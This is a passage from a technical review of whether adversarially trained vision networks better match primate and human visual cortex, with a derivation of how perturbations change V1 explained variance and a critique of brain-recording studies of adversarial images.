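Training networks for robustness and then measuring their similarity to the brain gives clearer results for V1. Kong and colleagues, for example, compared two adversarially trained networks with matched standard networks, and both robust networks predicted macaque V1 better. Their adversarial training differed widely. The ResNet-50 was trained on perturbations with an L2 limit of 3, and the ResNet-18 on perturbations with an L∞ limit of 0.5/255. In ResNet-50, predictions improved for most of the 166 neurons, so the gain did not come from a few unusual cells.

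V1 predictivity levelled off at an L2 limit of 0.5, a sixth of the limit used for the robust ResNet-50. Mild adversarial training is apparently enough to produce whatever change in the network improves its match to V1.

Training on images with random noise can also produce this change. In *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, Toosi and Issa compared adversarially trained ResNet50 networks with others trained on images with random Gaussian noise. Both kinds explained more V1 variance than conventional versions. The table shows how some of these networks performed under a weak attack with an L2 limit of 0.1.

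| Training | Unmodified images | Under attack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 75.4% | 52.3% | 69% |
| Weak noise | 39.4% | 36.0% | 91% |
| Medium noise | 23.8% | 22.2% | 94% |
| Strong noise | 10.6% | 10.2% | 96% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit of 3 | 58.5% | 57.8% | 99% |

The network trained with medium noise explained more V1 variance than the conventional network but was less than half as accurate under attack. It did keep a larger share of its accuracy, so whether it fits the original correlation depends on whether robustness means accuracy under attack or the share of accuracy kept.

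Even the share of accuracy kept does not closely match the V1 score. It rose with the amount of noise, but the V1 score was highest at the medium level. Toosi and Issa note that their best model of V1 was not their most robust network, and that a layer's V1 score was more closely related to how much it straightened films than to robustness.

These results fit the common-cause claim quite well. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise. If V1 scores rise because networks stop relying on fine detail, training with random noise should raise them too.

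### Adding V1-like parts before adversarial training

Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, asked how much adversarial training adds to a network that already imitates V1 circuitry. They gave the early layers of a ResNet50 up to four new parts:

- Centre-surround filters respond to the difference between the middle of a patch and its surroundings.
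- Local receptive fields give each position in the image its own filter.
- Tuned normalisation divides a unit's activity by that of units that look at the same place but respond to other features.
- Cortical magnification devotes more units to the centre of the image, as V1 does.

The researchers scored the networks on two of Brain-Score's V1 tests. One measures how much of the variance in the Freeman and Ziemba recordings a network explains. The other compares a layer's units with V1 cells on the distributions of 22 properties, such as preferred orientation and receptive field size. A perfect match scores 1.

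| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | V1 explained variance | Match to V1 cell properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 61.3% | 29.5% | 0.805 |
| With cortical magnification | 54.8% | 37.0% | 0.805 |
| With all four parts | 55.1% | 35.7% | 0.852 |
| With all four parts and adversarial training | 44.8% | 43.0% | 0.829 |

Adversarial training raised the explained variance by 7.3 percentage points in the network with all four parts and by 7.7 points in a version without the centre-surround filters. Each figure comes from a single network, but the standard deviation across repeated training runs of the simpler designs was at most 1.6 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Adversarial training evidently provides something that these four parts do not.

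It also made the networks less like V1 on the other test. The match to V1 cell properties fell from 0.852 to 0.829 with all four parts and from 0.857 to 0.819 without the centre-surround filters. The two tests can give different results because regression can give little weight to units that do not resemble V1 cells, whereas the test of cell properties measures the whole population. A robust layer may contain units that are more useful for predicting V1 even though its units as a group are less typical of V1.

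Pogoncheff and colleagues also found almost no improvement in robustness to common corruptions. Cortical magnification raised the explained variance by 7.5 points but did not improve overall accuracy on corrupted images. Of the components they tested separately, only tuned normalisation improved that accuracy, from 27.8% to 28.3%, and it slightly lowered the explained variance. Magnification also made the network less accurate on unmodified images, which may have hidden a small benefit. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers raised a V1 score through architecture alone and then tested robustness, and they saw no benefit from the higher score.

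### Decisions in V4 and IT

Adversarial training does not seem to improve the match to later visual areas. Qian and colleagues compared networks with recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques viewing 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. Their measure, decision variable correlation, excludes differences in the responses that don't help tell the objects apart.

For cats and dogs, say, the method works as follows:

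1. Reduce the neurons' responses, or the activations in the network's last layer before its class scores, to 25 principal components.
2. Find the direction in these components that best separates cats from dogs.
3. Record how far each image lies along this direction. This number is the decision variable, and an image near the middle is a hard one.
4. Correlate the decision variables of the monkey and the network across the cat images alone, then across the dog images alone.

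Keeping the categories separate prevents the correlation from being high merely because both the monkey and the network distinguish cats from dogs. The score is high only if both represent the same cats as unusually dog-like. The researchers average the score over all pairs of categories. To correct for noise, they split the neurons or units into two halves and divide the correlation between monkey and network halves by the correlation between halves of the same monkey or network. If these correlations are 0.2 and 0.5, the corrected score is 0.4.

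| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 conventional networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to mean much, since scores within the conventional group had a spread of about 0.05, but there is no sign of improvement. The robust networks closely match each other despite their different architectures, so adversarial training seems to push networks towards a common solution, though one that is no closer to the monkeys'.

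Lower accuracy is unlikely to be the reason. Robust networks usually classify unmodified images less accurately, but among the 43 conventional networks, the less accurate ones agreed better with the monkeys (r = −0.70). If robust networks followed the same trend, their lower accuracy should have raised their scores. However, the comparison did not use matched pairs, so differences in architecture could hide a small benefit of adversarial training.

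### Brain area or measure

Qian and colleagues used a different brain area and a different measure from Kong and colleagues, so their result alone cannot show which difference matters. Two of the other studies each varied one of these two factors.

| Area | Regression score | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Robust networks do better (Kong, Toosi and Issa, Pogoncheff) | Match to V1 cell properties falls (Pogoncheff) |
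| V4 and IT | The advantage disappears (Toosi and Issa) | Decision variable correlation does not improve (Qian) |

When Toosi and Issa applied the same measure to visual areas beyond V1, robust networks were no longer more brain-like than others, perhaps partly because they recognise objects less well. When Pogoncheff and colleagues used a different measure in V1, adversarial training lowered similarity to the brain instead of raising it. The finding that robust networks are more brain-like is therefore secure only for regression scores in V1.

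To fill the remaining gap, researchers could apply the same regression and the same comparison of cell properties to V1, V4 and IT, using matched pairs of robust and conventional networks. Decision variable correlation in V1 would be a weaker test. V1 cells respond to edges and stripes, so a direction that separates cats from dogs in their responses would depend mostly on accidental differences between the pictures.

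### Cause and effect

Training a network to be robust reliably raises its V1 regression score. The effect appears in both sets of macaque recordings, in matched architectures and in networks with V1-like parts. The original correlation included adversarially trained networks with high V1 scores. Their training would have raised those scores whether or not similarity to V1 protected them from attack, so the scores do not show that it did.

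The evidence that matching V1 makes a network robust is weaker. In the mouse study, the mouse target moved the L∞ figure only 0.0004 further than the shuffled target did, while adversarial training moves it about 0.0265 from the ordinary network's level. Matching human V1 also helped, and shuffled targets had no effect in that study, but matching every area beyond V2 helped more. The most relevant experiment, which used macaque V1, tested robustness to corruptions. V1 responses do seem to contain something that protects a network slightly, but the effect is much too small to explain the strong correlation across networks.

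Even if training for either similarity or robustness improved the other, that would not prove that they cause each other. Training for either one changes millions of weights at once and could produce a third property, such as less reliance on fragile detail, that improves both. The results for later areas also suggest that networks can become robust in more than one way. Matching IT makes networks more robust, yet adversarial training makes them robust without bringing them closer to IT. The solution that adversarial training finds may have more in common with the brain's in V1 than in IT.

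To separate these possibilities, researchers could train networks to match macaque V1 with several values of α and measure V1 explained variance and accuracy under AutoAttack at each value. If similarity to V1 protects a network, these networks should be about as robust as adversarially trained networks with the same V1 score. In a version of this test that has already been done, a VOneNet without noise was less robust than adversarially trained networks, although its V1 score is typical of theirs.

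## Do perturbations raise or lower the explained variance?

The correlations between V1 scores and robustness compare different networks, using V1 scores measured on unperturbed images. They therefore don't show whether an attack that lowers a network's accuracy also lowers its V1 explained variance. Taller adults weigh more on average, but a person who loses weight does not get shorter. The correlations would be the same whether attacks raised every network's V1 score, lowered it or left it unchanged.

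To measure the change, researchers have to score a network on perturbed images, which they can do in two ways:

- In a network-only test, the network sees the perturbed image, but the recorded neural response is to the original.
- In a joint test, the network and the animal both see the perturbed image.

In the network-only test, explained variance falls when the perturbation moves the network's predictions further from the neurons' responses to the original image, and rises when it moves them closer. This test doesn't measure how neurons react to perturbations. In the joint test, a fall usually means that the network and the neurons reacted differently to the perturbation, while a rise can occur if they reacted alike.

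### When only the network sees the perturbation

Suppose that a neuron's responses y have a variance of 1 across images. The usual regression gives a prediction p for each image and leaves a residual r = y − p. If E stands for the average across images, the explained variance is 1 − E[r²]. A perturbation changes the prediction by d, so the residual becomes r − d, and the new explained variance is

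1 − E[(r − d)²] = 1 − E[r²] + 2E[rd] − E[d²].

The explained variance therefore changes by

2E[rd] − E[d²].

The term E[d²] always reduces the explained variance, while 2E[rd] increases it if the perturbation tends to raise predictions that were too low and lower those that were too high.

Take a network with an explained variance of 0.40, which makes E[r²] equal to 0.60, and a perturbation with E[d²] = 0.05. Predictions then typically move by 0.22, or about a fifth of the standard deviation of the neuron's responses. If these movements are unrelated to the residuals, the explained variance falls to 0.35. For it to rise, 2E[rd] must exceed 0.05, which requires a correlation between r and d above

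0.025 / √(0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14.

| Correlation between r and d | Explained variance after the perturbation |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

The same amount of movement in the predictions can thus ruin the score or nearly double it, depending on its direction.

The correlation needed to raise the explained variance is lower for smaller perturbations. It equals ½√(E[d²]/E[r²]), so at E[d²] = 0.0005 it is only 0.014, which could easily arise by chance in a few hundred images. But the rise would be tiny, because at a correlation of c the explained variance can rise by at most c²E[r²], whatever the perturbation's size. For c = 0.1, this limit is 0.006. Noise in the recordings does not alter the sign of the change, because it adds to r but is unrelated to d.

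There is no evident reason why an attack on the class label would produce the necessary correlation. The attack uses neither the recorded responses nor the map from activations to neurons, and without these it can't be directed at the predictions that are too low.

For small perturbations, flipping the sign of every pixel change also flips the sign of d, so 2E[rd] changes sign and E[d²] stays the same. If an attack raised the explained variance, the reversed perturbation would therefore lower it. The reversed perturbation also makes the network more confident in the correct label, so attacks would raise the explained variance consistently only if the network's confidence in a label were linked to its errors in predicting a V1 neuron.

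A rise in explained variance could also come from overfitting. A map with 25 components, fitted to fewer than 300 images, may make predictions that vary too much. An attack that dampened the activations would pull those predictions towards the mean and reduce the error, without making the network any more like V1.

### Scoring by correlation and refitting the map

The derivation counts every departure from the recorded response as error, but Dapello and colleagues use a squared correlation, which is unaffected by errors in the mean or scale of the predictions. The table compares three perturbations of the example network, all with E[d²] = 0.05, assuming that the original predictions had the right mean and scale.

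| Effect on the predictions | 1 − E[r²] | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated change for each image | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| All rise by 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| All move 35% of the way to their mean | 0.35 | 0.40 |

An attack could therefore shift every prediction for a neuron without changing the V1 explained variance that Dapello and colleagues calculate, but the shift would lower the fraction of explainable variance that Cadena and colleagues report.

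Refitting the regression on the perturbed images' activations makes the score even less sensitive to the perturbation. The new map can undo any reversible linear change to the activations, so the score falls only if the activations carry less usable information about the neuron. The score can also rise if an attack computed from the correct label leaves a trace of that label in the activations, which the refitted map could use to predict neurons whose responses depend on the type of object. This effect should be smaller in V1 than in later areas.

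Researchers should keep the map fixed when testing whether a network's match to V1 is stable, because a fixed map shows whether the original predictions still hold after perturbation. Refitting the map shows only whether the information is still there.

### When the neuron sees the perturbation too

In the joint test, the neuron's response also changes, by an amount e. The residual becomes r + e − d, and the variance of the responses may change as well:

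explained variance = 1 − E[(r + e − d)²] / Var(y + e).

The next table continues the example. Any change in the neuron's response or the prediction has a mean square of 0.05 and is unrelated to the original responses and residuals.

| Neuron's response | Network's prediction | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | changes | 0.35 |
| changes | stays the same | 0.38 |
| changes | changes in an unrelated way | 0.33 |
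| changes | changes in the same way | 0.43 |

If the neurons do not respond to the perturbation, the joint test gives the same result as the network-only test. If they do respond, a perfectly stable network loses explained variance because it fails to predict the response. Robustness therefore helps in the joint test only to the extent that the neurons are robust too.

### Noise and the match between two networks

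None of the studies discussed here reports V1 explained variance for the same images before and after an attack, which would be a direct test. The closest studies replace the neurons with a second network, use another measure of similarity, or record from other brain areas.

In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They then measured how much of the variance in one network's activations the other explained, using the layer before the class scores. For five architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the explained variance on unmodified images ranged from 63.4% to 87.5%.

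They then added Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell notably, but they report that the explained variance "does not change much" even at the highest noise level. In this test a second network stood in for the brain, and the result shows that a perturbation can reduce classification accuracy while barely changing the match between two networks.

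The result probably depends on how alike the two networks are. They share an architecture and training images, so noise may move their activations in similar ways, as in the last row of the table above. A V1 neuron may not respond to noise as a network does. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack, and a perturbation computed for one network might disturb the other far less. Refitting the linear map at each noise level could also have kept the score up, but Dong and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

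### Brain scans of people viewing adversarial images

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, come closer to a joint test in V1. They scanned three people with fMRI while showing them 120 images:

- 40 ordinary photographs, which the network AlexNet classified correctly
- 40 perturbed versions that looked almost the same to people, but which AlexNet assigned to a wrong class with over 99% confidence
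- 40 images that looked like noise to people, but which AlexNet assigned to the photographs' classes with the same confidence

For each person, they used each of AlexNet's eight layers to predict responses in V1, V2, V3, V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, which helps recognise objects. This took 120 models in total. They fitted the models on the ordinary photographs and tested them on the perturbed photographs and the noise-like images, giving the network the same image the person saw. On the perturbed photographs, 113 of the 120 models predicted responses better than chance. On the noise-like images only nine did, and about six would pass by chance.

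The models still worked on adversarial images, but it is impossible to tell whether they worked less well than on ordinary ones, because Zhang and colleagues used all 40 ordinary photographs for fitting and so had no score on new, unperturbed photographs. The fitting set also included the original of each perturbed photograph, so a model that had memorised the response to each original could pass the test if the perturbation changed neither the activations nor the brain's response much.

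The study gives clearer evidence about those two changes. Zhang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to check whether the perturbed versions preserved the pattern of differences between responses to the photographs. The patterns matched better than chance in almost all the brain areas. In AlexNet, the match was closest in the early layers and weakened towards the output. Shallow to middle layers usually predict V1 best, so if attacks also disturb the early layers of other networks least, those networks' V1 predictions should be fairly stable.

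In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people as they viewed 48 images of faces and objects. Each image appeared in four versions: the original, one with Gaussian noise, and two that VGG19 misclassified as a gibbon. They made one of these two with PGD and the other with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which finds a perturbation by solving an optimisation problem. Both attacks could change colour values by up to 48 steps out of 255, twelve times the usual limit for ImageNet.

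They compared patterns of differences between images instead of explained variance. In one comparison, people saw the perturbed images while VGG19 saw the originals, the reverse of a test that perturbs only the network's images. V1 patterns for both kinds of attacked image correlated significantly with VGG19's patterns for the originals, averaged over its layers. V1 patterns for the original images and for images with Gaussian noise did not correlate significantly with them.

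There are good reasons to doubt the apparent finding that the attack made V1 more similar to the network. Networks usually predict responses to unperturbed images, so the lack of a significant correlation for the originals suggests that the recordings were too noisy to detect one. Each person saw each version of an image only twice, and Han and colleagues point to the weak fMRI signal. A correlation that is significant in one condition but not in another also does not show that the two conditions differ. The versions appeared in separate scanning runs, so differences between runs could have contributed too.

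Participants in the scanner judged whether successive images belonged to the same category, animate or inanimate. Their average accuracy was 97.5% for the originals, 97.7% for PGD, 96.6% for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 99.2% for Gaussian noise, with no significant differences. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise differently and that later areas may correct for it. This is possible, but the data are too weak to establish that V1 reacts differently.

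### How far a perturbation moves the predictions

In a network-only test, the loss of explained variance depends heavily on E[d²], and networks with equal scores on unperturbed images can differ greatly in how far their predictions move. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) measured this movement for 14 networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The study used four people's fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs and kept 515 of the photographs for testing. The responses came from three areas that are much later than V1 and respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places.

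They defined a model's sensitivity as the largest change in a predicted response that they could cause within a size limit:

s = max |g(f(x)) − g(f(x + δ))| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f gives the network's activations and g is the linear map to the brain. The main limit was an L2 norm of 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not notice.

The networks differed much more in sensitivity than in prediction accuracy, which had a normalised variance of only 0.001. In one example, a network correctly predicted that the face area would respond strongly to a photograph of a face, but an almost invisible perturbation pushed the prediction well outside its normal range. Noise made by shuffling the perturbation had little or no effect. The adversarially trained models were much more stable than the others.

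Such differences would matter in a network-only test because the loss of explained variance grows with the square of the distance the predictions move. Suppose two networks each have an explained variance of 0.40, and an attack typically moves the first network's predictions by 0.05 standard deviations and the second's by 0.20. If the movements are unrelated to the residuals, the first network's explained variance falls by 0.0025 and the second's by 0.04. A robust network might therefore keep more of its explained variance under attack, even if its score on unperturbed images were no higher.

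The sensitivities are upper limits for an attack on the class label. For a small perturbation of size ε, the predicted response changes by about

|d| ≈ ε‖∇p‖ · |cos φ|,

where ∇p is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels and φ the angle between this gradient and the perturbation. McNeal and Ratan Murty's attack makes the cosine close to 1. For a random direction among 150,528 pixel values, it is typically about 1/388, which explains why shuffled noise does so little. An attack on the label probably falls somewhere in between, but they did not test one.

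McNeal and Ratan Murty tested whether perturbations transfer from one model to another. Perturbations designed for one conventional model barely changed the predictions of the others, so equally accurate models were sensitive to different patterns. Perturbations from the adversarially trained models transferred better. When larger changes were allowed, these perturbations also became meaningful to people. For example, raising the predicted response of the face area made images look more like faces.

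The models of V1 may be more stable than those McNeal and Ratan Murty tested, which used activations only from the second half of each network, where a perturbation has passed through more layers and may have grown more. Their L2 limit of 5 is also 33 times the limit of 0.15 in the studies that found the correlation. If predictions change in proportion to the perturbation, dividing its size by 33 divides E[d²] by about 1,100.

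The linear map also affects stability. The related conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, reports that maps using few activations improved robustness by up to 51% without lowering prediction accuracy. A fall in explained variance under attack could therefore come partly from how researchers fitted the map.

McNeal and Ratan Murty calculated every response to the perturbed images rather than measuring it, so none of this shows how the brain responds to them. They assume that imperceptible changes should barely alter the brain's responses. This is an open question, and recordings from monkeys suggest that some neurons are not this stable.

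### How far a perturbation moves the neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a macaque. They used a network as a stand-in for the monkey's brain and improved it over six days of recording:

1. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to predict the responses at 21 recording sites, starting from a random map on the first day.
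2. They ran PGD on this model to find perturbations that should change a site's response as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed images and recorded the responses.
4. They retrained the model on these recordings and repeated the procedure with new images the next day.

To compare neurons with network units, the researchers divided the average change in each neural site's or unit's response by its standard deviation across unperturbed images. The perturbations had L2 norms from 1 to 10. At a norm of 1, people could tell a perturbed image from its original only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

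The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last layer before the class scores of an ordinary ResNet50, as one would expect if the brain is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than the same kind of unit in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons are probably more sensitive than these measurements suggest, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on network units used exact gradients and 100 random starts. The changes at a norm of 1 in the neurons also grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second and sixth days.

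The perturbations could override a site's normal selectivity for object categories. At an average norm of 4.0, perturbed images from the category that normally drove a site least produced responses as strong as those from the category that drove it most. At a norm of 10, they produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the category that normally drove the site most. Most of these perturbed images still did not look like that category.

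These sites lie several stages beyond V1, so the numbers do not apply to V1 neurons. But most visual information reaches IT through V1, so V1's responses must contain some trace of the perturbations. The trace could be very small in each neuron and grow on the way to IT, much as perturbations grow through the layers of a network. We therefore can't assume that e is exactly zero in a joint test in V1, though it may be close to zero.

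The result also weakens one reason to expect brain-like networks to be robust, the belief that the brain's own neurons ignore small perturbations. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why people still seem hard to fool. The brain may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons, or human vision may be less robust than it appears and nobody has attacked it well enough to show this.

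Perturbations designed for networks have much less effect on neurons. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded from face-selective IT neurons in two monkeys. They altered pictures of human faces, monkey faces and noise to resemble another category, then trained a classifier on the neurons' responses to see which category the altered images evoked.

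Yuan and colleagues used one method to attack a group of 14 networks. A mean squared change of only 2.1, with colour values running from 0 to 255, was enough to make these networks mistake half of the human faces for monkey faces. Even at a mean squared change of 800, perturbations made this way hardly affected how the neurons categorised the images. Methods that used a model of the neurons, or that blended in features of monkey faces, had some success at that size. Changes this large are easy to see. Guo and colleagues put the L2 norms in Yuan and colleagues' study at 21 to 43, well above the range in their own.

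Together, the two studies suggest that the target of an attack matters as much as its size. IT neurons react to tiny perturbations designed for them, but much larger perturbations designed for networks do not disrupt their categorisation of faces. The second case is closer to a joint test, where the perturbation targets the network's label. However, the classifier registered only changes between human-like and monkey-like responses, so the neurons' responses may have changed in other ways.

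Yuan and colleagues also effectively ran a joint test in IT. They fitted network-based models to neural responses and tested them on image categories left out of the fitting. Models fitted on unmodified images predicted responses to altered images much worse than responses to new images of familiar categories. The score was a squared, noise-corrected correlation, so a shift or rescaling of the predictions cannot explain the drop.

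But the models did about as badly when Yuan and colleagues fitted them on one category of unmodified images and tested them on another. The drop therefore seems to reflect unfamiliar images in general, not adversarial changes in particular. The conclusion held for eight networks, including a VOneNet, and four regression methods. A joint test in V1 would need a similar control, with unperturbed images that differ from the fitting set as much as the perturbed ones do.

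Prince and colleagues' experiment using models to control IT neurons suggests that adversarial training makes a model's predictions more accurate for altered images. Their conventional and adversarially trained (robust) ResNet-50s predicted responses to natural images almost equally well. But responses reliably followed the predicted levels for images made with the robust model, and followed them much less closely for images made with the conventional one. In the joint test's terms, d matched e better for the robust model. These images contained visible changes to contours and textures, though, so the result may not hold for small perturbations. It may not hold in V1 either.

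### What a direct test in V1 would require

Researchers could run a network-only test without new recordings. They would fit the usual map on unperturbed images, attack the network on held-out images and compare the new predictions with the existing V1 responses. Repeating the test with shuffled and reversed versions of each perturbation would show whether any change was specific to the attack. Comparing matched pairs, such as a conventional and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, would show whether robust networks keep more of their V1 explained variance.

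The Freeman and Ziemba recordings used textures and noise, which have no correct ImageNet class, so the attack would have to move the network away from whatever class it gives the unperturbed image. Dapello and colleagues calculated their final V1 scores on only 315 images, while Dong and colleagues found that explained variance between networks did not settle until around 3,000. The small number of images is less of a problem for a network-only test, because it compares two scores on the same images and responses, so much of the sampling error cancels out.

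A joint test is harder because it requires new recordings of very small changes. An ordinary 8-bit display cannot show the weakest L∞ perturbations from the original study, and larger ones would still produce changes that are hard to separate from noise. If a neuron's average response has a reliability of 0.75 and the image-driven variance is set to 1, the noise in the difference between two such averages has a variance of 0.67, which is 13 times the mean squared change of 0.05 in the example. Researchers would have to average over many presentations and images, and intermix original and perturbed images within each session so that slow drifts in the recordings did not look like an effect of the attack.
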